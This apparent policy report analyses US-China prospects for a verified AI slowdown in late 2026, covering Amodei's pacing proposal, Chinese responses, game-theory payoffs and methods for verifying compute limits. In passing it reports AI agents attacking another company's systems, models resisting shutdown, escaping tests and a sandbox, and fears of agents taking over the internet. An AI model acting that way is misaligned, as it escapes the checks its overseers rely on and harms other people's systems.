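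The administration does not oppose every restriction on AI. According to the Washington Examiner, the administration had pressed Anthropic to disable two of its most advanced models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. American officials were evidently willing to stop a company from offering a powerful model when they thought China might benefit, but they have shown much less interest in limits that would apply to both countries. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said AI is valuable for global competition, which makes it hard for them to "take aggressive action together".

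Trump's position makes Xi's hard to assess. China risks little by calling for cooperation when the United States is known to dislike regulation, and it has used American refusals to its advantage before, after the Paris summit. If Xi had been eager for a slowdown, he could have proposed one at Shenzhen and let Trump reject it publicly. But he may have been privately willing to accept limits and kept quiet because Trump was almost certain to refuse, in which case an offer would have shown Washington what China might concede and gained nothing in return. The published accounts of the 2026 meetings are consistent with both explanations.

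Nothing in those accounts suggests that Trump offered to slow American laboratories if China slowed its own, or that Xi asked him to, so neither leader appears to have tested the other's willingness to accept limits. China's response to an American proposal for comparable limits, with some means of checking them, would reveal far more about its intentions than another promise of human control.

### The November round

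The New York talks were supposed to lead to a second exchange by the end of November. Bessent, who led the American side in September, did not mention one in remarks Reuters reported on 20 November. The omission is weak evidence either way, because he was describing the leaders' meeting and ten days of the month remained. The conversation between Trump and Xi was separate from the promised exchange between officials, and it remains unconfirmed whether that exchange took place or what came of it.

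If they did meet, two results would be worth looking for: a shared definition of frontier AI, which Triolo had hoped for from the first session, and a named office in each capital to answer the incident channel. Either would be a small achievement, but officials negotiating a slowdown would need both.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They will still have tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce to settle, so they will again have to divide their attention between trade and AI. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting from "a very realistic point of view".

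## China's answer to the call for a slowdown, September to December 2026

On 12 September 2026, twelve days before Xi met Trump at the White House, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs a third American developer, soon endorsed it. Neither president is known to have offered the other a slowdown, so the Chinese replies to Amodei are the closest thing to an answer from Beijing. They are a poor substitute for an official answer, partly because the essay asked for more than a slowdown.

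### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was alarmed that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, because companies were using it to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the whole internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

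He called his remedy "pacing" and distinguished it from a halt. Companies would continue training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Each leading company would therefore give independent evaluators much the same access as its own employees, as banks sometimes give government supervisors. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

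The resident evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan most useful for an agreement with China, because they offer a possible means of verification. They could tell whether a laboratory had delayed a training run, which a foreign government cannot do from outside. Amodei acknowledged, however, that checking compliance across borders would be hard.

Amodei was much less accommodating on reciprocity. He wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but also that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He wanted Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). He told readers that one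 advantage of coordinated pacing was that it need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI".

### Why a Chinese refusal is hard to interpret

If China agreed to slow down by the same proportion as the United States, it would be agreeing to stay second. Suppose Chinese models are nine months behind American ones, at the upper end of recent estimates, and both countries halve their pace. The gap in ability would stay the same, but Chinese developers would need eighteen months to reach today's American level, and longer if Washington tightened chip controls in the meantime.

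Amodei's plan was more one-sided than that. He wanted democratic countries to slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). American companies could therefore slow down less if Chinese companies narrowed the gap slightly, while Chinese restraint would allow them to slow down more without obliging them to do so.

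A government opposed to every slowdown would have rejected this proposal, and one willing to accept equal limits very likely would have too, so a refusal does little to show which position China held. Acceptance would have been strong evidence that China was willing to slow down, because the terms were worse than any it had said it wanted.

Amodei also had no power to carry out his offer, and the US government did not want a slowdown. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The US government had not publicly asked China whether it would. On 13 September, Trump also dismissed the idea. If Beijing had embraced Amodei's plan, it would have been accepting an invitation from a company whose own government disagreed with the plan.

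Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, if Washington wants China's cooperation on frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

### The ministries

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied on Monday 14 September that all parties should promote the "open and inclusive development" of AI, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern it. According to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), he was responding to a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American national security, which fits his answer. In the remarks that news outlets quoted, Guo did not mention the pace of development or what China would want in return for slowing down.

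Some accounts make the ministry sound more definite than Guo's quoted words do. ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) says that both presidents had rejected a slowdown, and cites Guo's remark for the Chinese side. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, writes that the ministry dismissed the proposals as fearmongering designed to preserve American supremacy, but that charge came mostly from others. Still, Guo could easily have said that China would study any proposal that treated countries equally. He made a general complaint instead, which is mild evidence that Beijing was not interested in exploring the idea.

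On the same day, a Chinese standards committee published its own warning that AI had begun to accelerate its own progress, so "fear-mongering" also cannot have meant all talk of losing control. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian, quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, who saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. It also quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, who said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Both can be right, since Wagner was talking about the danger and Su about who would set the terms.

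Reports differ on what the Commerce Ministry was replying to. Stan reports that it called Amodei's essay "further proof" of an American pursuit of technological hegemony. In the Associated Press account carried by ABC News, the ministry was responding to American security agencies, which had accused Chinese developers of maliciously "distilling" American models, or training their own models on the answers of stronger ones. The ministry called the accusation groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. It may have made two statements, or Stan may have connected one statement to the wrong target. In both accounts the ministry complained about American dominance, but neither account gives its view of an equal slowdown.

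### The Global Times campaign

The *Global Times* had published its editorial the day before Guo spoke. It called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb China's AI and exclude China from global governance, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial added that shutting China out would "significantly increase the trial-and-error costs and risks of loss of control". Although it accused Amodei of exaggerating danger for gain, it treated loss of control as a real risk and argued that nobody could manage it without China.

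Over the next few days the paper interviewed several Chinese analysts. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, pointed out that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while restricting the chips and computing power it needs. Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that AI governance should not become a way to lock in existing advantages. He also complained that American anxiety about China was pushing safety and long-term risks aside in Washington, which suggests that he takes those risks seriously.

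Much of the coverage concerned Anthropic's motives, and the paper had a reasonable case. It noted that the essay appeared a day after news of the company's plans for a share sale, which might raise $100 billion. Anthropic had also signed large contracts for computing power, including one worth $45 billion with the data centre company Nscale and another worth more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, thought the leading companies were trying to turn a temporary lead into permanent rules. Liu Dian of Fudan argued that the rules would slow the leaders least, because large companies can afford outside audits and extra tests more easily than small ones.

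Amodei could still be right about the danger, since a company can profit from a true warning. But a company that has bought ten years of computing power will be under pressure to use it, which bears on whether Beijing should accept an American promise without verification.

Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the paper that "no company will actually slow down" (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). He thought each company wanted its rivals to slow down while it kept going. Bessent had said much the same about China a week earlier. Qi also quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade institute in Beijing, who called for coordination, "especially among major economies", but did not say whether it should cover the pace of development.

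### Huawei and the case for speeding up

On 17 September Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, gave reporters in Shanghai a reason for China to go faster that had little to do with Amodei's terms. He said American companies had so much computing power that perhaps only they knew how advanced their models were, so they might perceive a kind of risk that Chinese developers could not. Chinese companies might need to speed up until they "could also feel the risks", according to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier* (2026).

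Xu wanted to balance development with risk management, and the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reports that he expected Chinese companies to judge the dangers as American ones do once they reached the same level. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab partly agreed. She said that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster and closer to the frontier. That explains why the two countries disagree, but it does not follow that China should accelerate.

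Xu's argument has two problems. The first is that a developer can learn about a danger without reproducing it, as the Chinese standards committee did when it listed foreign cases of models resisting shutdown and escaping from tests. China also had some experience of its own, since a Chinese model had got around a British testing sandbox that August. The second and more serious problem is timing. If China waits until its own models are frightening before it considers restraint, two countries will have such models instead of one. Amodei estimates that serious damage could be less than a year away.

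Xu's premise is also hard to reconcile with the *Global Times* coverage. A day before he spoke, the newspaper cited a Stanford report that put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, and presented the slowdown as a panicked reaction to Chinese success. Xu thought Chinese developers were too far behind to see what the Americans saw, though both claims give China a reason to keep going.

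Huawei has an interest in China's answer because it is the country's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment used to train advanced models. It owes much of that position to the American controls on Nvidia's chips. On the same day, Xu said that Huawei could not make enough equipment to meet Chinese demand. He was speaking for the company, and his remarks do not commit the government.

### Which objections a better offer could meet

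The September objections differ in what it would take to remove them.

| Objection | Who raised it | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| China would have to slow down while the chip controls stayed | Xiang Ligang | Easing the controls as part of the deal |
| The rules would make the American lead permanent | Xin Qiang, Zhang Xiaorong | Limits that weigh more heavily on the leader |
| Tests and audits favour large, established companies | Liu Dian | Lighter duties for smaller developers |
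| Companies would not keep their promises | Ma Jihua | Verification |
| Chinese developers cannot yet perceive the danger | Eric Xu | Time to catch up, or convincing evidence from American laboratories |

Most of the objections concern the terms of a slowdown. Peter Salib, an American legal scholar, accepted the main objection in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), writing that China would not agree to a pacing deal that left it permanently in second place. Xu's objection, however, would apply even to an equal slowdown, at least until Chinese models improved.

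A government that wanted no slowdown at all would still have been glad to see its newspapers discuss chips, because complaining about unfair terms is a more respectable way to refuse than rejecting a slowdown outright. Amodei had made that complaint easy to make. The number of rows in the table therefore does not show that China is mostly willing to slow down.

### The Qiushi essay

In November *Qiushi* published an essay by 青原, and Matt Sheehan found its language on existential risk unusually strong. Its warning about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster until people can no longer follow it, matches the first of Amodei's two worries.

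The Party uses the journal to explain its thinking to its officials. After November, it was harder for anyone in Beijing to dismiss the fear of extinction as an American invention, because it had appeared in the Party's own journal.

But 青原 did not call for a slowdown, and the essay's remedies are poorly suited to the danger it describes. If AI could suddenly go from manageable to uncontrollable, regulators might have little time to notice that a red line was near. Starting with international cooperation on disaster relief, as 青原 suggested, would not give them more time. A reader who took the warning literally would probably want slower development, or at least a limit on AI self-improvement. If one of 青原's red lines forbade AI to build its successors without human involvement, laboratories would have to slow down in practice.

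By late 2026, Party writers could describe the danger in terms close to Amodei's and still leave out his remedy. This makes it less likely that China is reluctant because nobody senior takes the risk seriously, and more likely that it has other reasons, such as fear of permanent inferiority or a belief that the state can manage the risk without slowing development.

### Anthropic delays a model

About ten weeks after Ma Jihua predicted that no company would slow down, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Faisal reports that the company wanted to protect its models against theft, clean up some of its training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Altman said the same day that OpenAI had also slowed its internal work, "at a real competitive cost".

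The delay had an obvious weakness as a signal to China. Anthropic did not make it conditional on anything a Chinese company did, so Chinese developers gained six weeks and had no reason to reciprocate. No Chinese laboratory is known to have announced a similar delay. It would be harsh to read much into that, since the leading American company can give up a few weeks more easily than a company trying to catch it.

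Amodei offered China no better terms in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), again proposing coordination with Beijing on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first. But he praised the two governments' new channel for AI incidents.

A week later, Amodei sounded more open to a halt. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a pause in frontier development only as a verifiable global freeze that included China. This comes closer to mutual restraint than anything in the September essay, because both countries would stop and each could verify that the other had. It would also keep the United States ahead while the freeze lasted.

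### "Development is paramount"

The fullest Chinese response to the second round of American calls came on 2 December, at a forum on AI governance at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore co-hosted the forum. Faisal, drawing on a report in the *South China Morning Post*, describes the panel as a direct answer to Amodei and Altman.

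"Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. He did not want restrictions that held AI back "simply because of one concern or another". He was objecting to slowing down itself. Gao did not mention chips or the American lead in the remarks Faisal quotes, so a fairer offer might not have changed his mind. His seat on the committee makes his views better evidence of official thinking than those of the September commentators, though he does not set policy.

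Gao's one exception was that he would restrict systems able to exceed their original design or change their own objectives. If taken seriously, this exception could be large, since Amodei also wanted a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The two might well have agreed to restrict the same system, but Amodei would slow all development toward such systems, while Gao would wait until one had these abilities.

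Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to letting a few company chiefs decide how fast the technology should move. He said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, and that governments should treat AI safety like civil aviation, with strict requirements for companies and plenty of room for innovation. Civil aviation rules can slow companies more than his comparison suggests. Regulators keep a new airliner out of service until its maker has shown that it is safe, and in 2019 China was the first country to ground Boeing's 737 MAX. But certification is designed to protect passengers from unsafe finished aircraft, and an AI agent can cause harm earlier, by breaking into another company's network during a test months before anyone sells it.

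Xue Lan, the Tsinghua policy scholar who had discussed a "pause button" in *People's Daily* that summer, moderated the panel. He was more cautious than the other two and warned that the companies behind the leading models might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. In Faisal's account, he did not call for a slowdown, but his warning is still a serious problem for Gao's position. A rule aimed only at systems that can escape their design works only if developers can identify those systems beforehand. Otherwise, the rule takes effect after the accident, and the only way to gain time is to slow development.

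Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the opening speeches, in which Harry Shum, who chairs the host university's council, said the question for AI had moved from what it can do to what it should do. It did not mention the argument over a slowdown. The reporter may have left after the speeches. But if Beijing had wanted to use the forum to send Washington a refusal, Xinhua would have been the natural place to print Gao's remark.

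## Whether reciprocity and verification would change China's answer

Equal limits and inspections would remove some of the objections that Chinese commentators raised in September, but perhaps not the ones that matter most in Beijing. Verification addresses the fear of being cheated, but a government that expects to lose from a freeze even if every country complies would need different terms.

### Three versions of one choice

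Suppose two countries must each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race. The table shows three ways a country might score the possible outcomes, where a higher score is better.

| Outcome for the country | Trust problem | Cheating problem | Second-place problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 | 5 |

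In the trust problem, a country would rather restrain alongside its rival than exploit its rival's restraint, and it worries only about being left behind. If it believes the rival will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when *p* exceeds two-thirds. Below that, two governments that would both prefer a slowdown will race anyway.

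In the cheating problem, racing alone is worth 5 and mutual restraint is worth 4, and racing is better whatever the rival does. Trust makes no difference, because a country that is sure its rival will restrain still does better by racing. Inspections can help. If a country caught cheating gets only 2, because its rival starts racing too, and inspectors catch cheating with probability *q*, then cheating is worth 5 − 3*q*. This falls to 4 when *q* is one-third, which makes a country just willing to restrain if it is certain its rival will too. With better inspections, a country can be less certain. If inspectors catch half of all cheating and warn the victim in time to resume racing, a country needs to be only two-thirds sure that its rival will restrain.

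A freeze would keep the country that is behind in second place, so its payoff from joint restraint is only 1.5, compared with 2 from a race. It will therefore refuse even if inspectors catch every violation. It would agree only if the freeze became more valuable to it or the race became less attractive.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same. This argument covers the first two problems but not the third.

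The scores also depend on how dangerous a government thinks AI is. If China's leaders came to believe that an open race would probably end in loss of control, they might score it at 1, and a freeze that left China in second place would then look better than racing. What *Qiushi* publishes about an intelligence explosion therefore matters, even when the accompanying policy advice is mild.

### What would show which problem China has

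A government that distrusted the United States would seek reassurance by asking what American laboratories were doing, and it might match small American steps to see whether more followed.

If China were reluctant to accept mutual restraint because it feared cheating, it would want to discuss detection and penalties, and would bargain hard over who inspects whom. It would have little interest in inspections if its concern were being left in second place, and would talk instead about chips, equal rights and the American lead.

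China's public statements fit the second-place problem best. Most of the September commentators complained about the terms, and Ma Jihua was unusual in predicting that companies would break their promises. But their complaints do not show which terms, if any, Beijing would accept.

We would learn far more from Beijing's reply to a specific private offer of easier access to chips in return for inspected limits on both sides. If Chinese officials began arguing about the number of inspectors, China's concern about being in second place would be real but negotiable. If they still refused, they would probably be objecting to slowing down itself, as Gao Wen seemed to do in December.

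### What Chinese officials have said

No Chinese official appears to have publicly offered to limit frontier AI development if the United States did the same, asked for a way to verify such a limit, or said that China would admit foreign inspectors to its AI data centres. The Foreign Ministry's September reply to Amodei mentioned none of these, and the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on gives neither government a right to check anything.

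Beijing does not appear to have publicly ruled out inspections either, but Washington is not known to have proposed any for it to accept or reject. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026) wrote on 3 September that China had yet to set out publicly "a clear agenda or specific objectives" for the AI dialogue. Xiao is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, so this criticism comes from inside the Chinese policy world.

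China has accepted inspection in other fields. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit Chinese chemical plants as they visit American ones, including commercial factories with trade secrets to protect. This is a useful precedent for inspecting data centres. But the convention did not require China to stay behind any other country in making chemicals, so it does not show that Beijing would accept a freeze.

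Recent technology disputes are less encouraging. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. Xiao mentions a similar case, in which China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a back door in Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba then banned the model internally. Neither dispute was about arms control, but some verification proposals would require Beijing to trust American chips to report on their own activity.

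### What Chinese experts have said

Chinese scientists and scholars have gone further than officials on verification. Those who signed the 2024 Venice statement asked for research into ways for states to check each other's training runs, and Dong has since called for independent checks that protect trade secrets.

Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, is more doubtful. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), Sun describes mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities as "difficult to achieve in the near term". Verification problems and a lack of strategic trust make it even harder. Sun is writing about military systems, where secrecy is greatest, and recommends starting with less sensitive subjects. If Beijing comes to see frontier AI as a strategic capability, the same objection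 will apply to commercial laboratories.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) records a consensus that private American and Chinese experts reached in Beijing in October 2025. The participants, who included Gong Ke, wanted both governments to promote AI safety red lines at the United Nations. They also wanted leading laboratories and safety experts to hold a dialogue on loss of control, protected from pressures in the wider relationship. For the near term, they thought it realistic to make the two countries' testing methods compatible without adopting a single standard.

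They also proposed that neither country carry out cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. This is one clear case of mutual restraint, but it would protect AI development rather than slow it. Their recommendations on AI do not mention inspecting data centres or monitoring computing power. The nearest equivalent is a suggestion, in a passage on trade, that governments consider technology for tracing supply chains. Its purpose was to speed up civilian trade, but a similar system could help count chips.

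### Counting chips

Most proposals for verifying a slowdown begin with hardware, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into tracking new chips, finding existing ones and making sure that monitored chips are not used for anything forbidden.

New chips are the easiest part to verify because so few companies supply them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced processors. Three firms make the high-speed memory those processors need, and one Dutch company supplies the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and track it to a known data centre. They would also need access to China's own chip factories, which matter more each year as export controls push Chinese companies towards Huawei.

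Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that companies have bought about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to particular companies. It could attribute another 1.12 million only to China as a whole, and about 3.4 million belong to small or unknown owners elsewhere. Better records would probably help trace many of the remaining chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten still expect around a million to stay unaccounted for. Even one per cent of that million would be 10,000 chips.

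Chips could also report their own location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which servers around the world measure how long a chip takes to answer them, which limits how far the chip can be from each server. But someone who extracted the chip's secret digital key could make another device answer in its place.

### Finding hidden data centres

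Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual on such a small building. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The chillers for 1,000 chips look like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container.

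Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a government hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though a site near the upper end would be difficult to hide.

How much this matters depends on the limit. Four of the eight proposals reviewed would ban training runs that use more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ depending on the proposal. Suppose each hidden chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. A secret site with 10,000 chips would pass a limit of 10²⁵ in about a month but would need nearly eight years to reach 10²⁷. A site with 100,000 chips could reach the higher limit in under ten months. A high limit is therefore much easier to police, but it allows more powerful models.

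A state might try to evade verification by hiding a data centre on the seabed. The Chinese company Highlander already runs a commercial underwater data centre off Hainan. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model on 100,000 chips underwater. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would not. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and technicians cannot easily replace a cable inside a sealed capsule. Teague and colleagues think underground sites or disguised factories are more likely hiding places.

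### Inspecting data centres and training runs

At a declared data centre, inspectors can count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart point out that this could start immediately if governments allowed it. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require continuous on-site checks. If inspectors could not tell whether chips were doing forbidden work, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

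Knowing where the chips are does not show whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions, since the same machines can do either. One way to check is to account for the chips' time. A centre with 20,000 chips has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its owner can prove that customers used 13.5 million of them, 900,000 remain unaccounted for. At the speed assumed above, that is enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, well under a limit of 10²⁵. But ten such centres working together, each with the same gap, could exceed the limit.

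Inspectors would check the owner's records by repeating a sample of the declared work on computers that both governments trusted. They could also compare the records with the centre's electricity use, or restrict the connections between groups of chips. Restricting the connections would hinder training one large model across the groups, which requires moving a great deal of data between them, but would still allow the chips to answer questions, which requires moving little. Scher and Thiergart consider this restriction promising because inspectors would not need to see any code.

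All these checks can miss more efficient training methods, which could let a laboratory train a model with a forbidden level of ability without exceeding the computing limit. Governments would then have to keep lowering that limit, extending it to smaller sites that are easier to hide.

People may notice violations that technical monitoring misses. Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence among their six layers of verification, and consider these three the closest to ready. A secret run on tens of thousands of chips would involve many engineers and suppliers. But an engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret state project could go to prison in either country, so nobody knows how often people would report one.

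The more technical layers of verification need years of further work, but Amodei thought AI might become dangerous within six to twelve months. A deal made that quickly would have to rely mainly on inspectors on site, which would require Beijing and Washington to grant more access than any other method.

### Secrets and open models

Inspectors who could confirm that a data centre was not training a forbidden model might also learn how its permitted models work, who its customers are and whether the armed forces use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as a scheme that proves one side is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. Its *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explores several possible agreements. In *AI Verification* (2026), Harack is optimistic that new tools could achieve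 that ideal.

China and the United States would each suspect a monitoring device made in the other's country. They could build one together and let each side take samples apart, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine the hardest part, which is how the two countries would check each other's enforcement.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pose a different difficulty. Scher and Thiergart suggest controlling how people use a model by keeping its weights inside a guarded data centre, which is impossible once a company has published them. Anyone can also train a published model further, often with far less computing power than it took to build, so a cheater could start from a strong model and need only a small hidden site. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so Beijing is partly responsible for solving this problem.

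Openness makes some verification easier, because American officials can download a published Chinese model and test it for dangerous abilities without asking anyone. Chinese officials cannot examine the weights of a closed American model, so a limit on the abilities of released models would be easier to verify for Chinese companies than for American ones. Neither government could use such tests on a model that a company had kept secret.

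An agreement could exempt existing open models and limit only new training runs, but it would still have to specify whether companies may publish new models.

### Threats and a better offer

Salib and Simon Goldstein start from the second-place problem and concede that China will not accept permanent inferiority. They also argue that the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. This threat, presumably to hold back China's AI if Beijing refused, would make racing less attractive in the example.

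Suppose American pressure lowers the value of racing to China from 2 to 1 whenever Washington knows that China is racing. China would then prefer a freeze worth 1.5 to an open race, but secret racing would still be worth 5 until somebody discovered it. Even if Beijing trusted Washington to comply, inspectors would have to catch seven in eight violations before compliance became China's better choice. If Washington made the freeze worth 3 to China instead of applying pressure, perhaps by easing chip controls, inspectors would need to catch only two in three. With these numbers, a better offer is more effective than a threat, but neither works without verification.

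Threats also invite retaliation. China licenses exports of rare earths, which American chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, and the Chinese participants in the October 2025 meeting described these controls as a response to American restrictions. Both sides at the meeting agreed that full economic separation would be "unbearable", so threats by either side to restrict trade in general would be powerful but hard to believe. A slowdown achieved through any kind of pressure would confirm the *Global Times*' charge that AI safety is a way to hold China back, and Chinese leaders might comply only until the pressure eased.

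The argument for Salib and Goldstein's approach is that a fair offer alone may not be enough. A country that expects to catch up soon has little reason to accept any limit unless refusing would leave it worse off. The threat also looks less like coercion if the proposed limits bind American laboratories equally.

### Practical work despite distrust

Xiao would begin with problems that do not threaten either country's position. The two governments could work together against AI misuse by terrorists and criminals, draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities, and agree on which infrastructure deserves protection. A technical group could meet regularly to compare testing methods and release practices, and relevant agencies could name emergency contacts. Xiao also asks governments not to announce new sanctions just before a meeting. Washington ignored this advice when it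 tightened chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit.

Xiao identifies an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, because companies and universities understand frontier AI while governments make the decisions. Any verification scheme would face this problem, since officials who cannot interpret a training log would not know whether someone had falsified it.

None of these measures would slow AI development, and Xiao does not say they would. Better testing could even help companies release powerful models sooner. The case for starting with these measures is stronger if Beijing only lacks trust, because regular contact might raise its confidence from one-half to two-thirds, enough to change its choice in the example. But if Beijing fears permanent second place, even years of friendly technical meetings would not change its answer.

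### The fear that China would use a pause to catch up

Many Americans expect China to take advantage of any pause. If Chinese models are nine months behind and American laboratories stop for a year while Chinese ones secretly continue at the same speed, China will end the year three months ahead. Bessent's claim that the Chinese "won't pause" rests on a similar fear.

Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, replies that this argument is wrong about Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in missiles that did not exist. The simple calculation is also doubtful because a follower moves fast partly by learning from published results and the leader's own models. Chinese laboratories would probably slow down somewhat as they reached the frontier and had to make new advances themselves. With fewer chips,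 they might not pass it quickly.

Even so, a deal may require letting China catch up somewhat. An equal freeze keeps China second, but a common ceiling would let Chinese companies reach today's American level and then require both countries to stop there. That would largely solve the second-place problem, but it would also end the American lead, which Amodei, Bessent and Trump all want to keep. Americans who want a slowdown that China would accept may therefore have to choose between the slowdown and the lead. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) considers this choice from a British perspective. It takes Anthropic's warning seriously but objects to its use as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories.

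Some Chinese insiders distrust the idea of copying nuclear arms control. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a visitor to Beijing recalls telling a counterpart that Washington and Moscow needed more than ten years after the 1962 Cuban missile crisis to begin coordinating on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well" for Moscow. This is one remark by an unnamed person in an opinion article, but the worry is reasonable. Better inspections would not remove it, because American cheating was not what made the Soviet Union lose the Cold War.

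Ten days before Trump and Xi met at the White House, the Atlantic Council published *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose full headline added "Don't count them out either." The first half of that advice has been right so far. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the two governments to explore pacing in their September dialogue, but the published results do not show that they did.

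### The Manchester Compact and other coming tests

The next test of China's interest in a deal will come at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trump and Xi could instruct their officials to define frontier AI, or to study how compliance with a limit could be checked, without committing to a limit. Either instruction would require little of either government and would reveal more about China's interest than another statement about human control. A Chinese request to discuss how to monitor American data centres would be especially informative, because a government with no interest in a deal would have little reason to ask.

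Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the plan on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and proposed four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check that developers are managing those risks. AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

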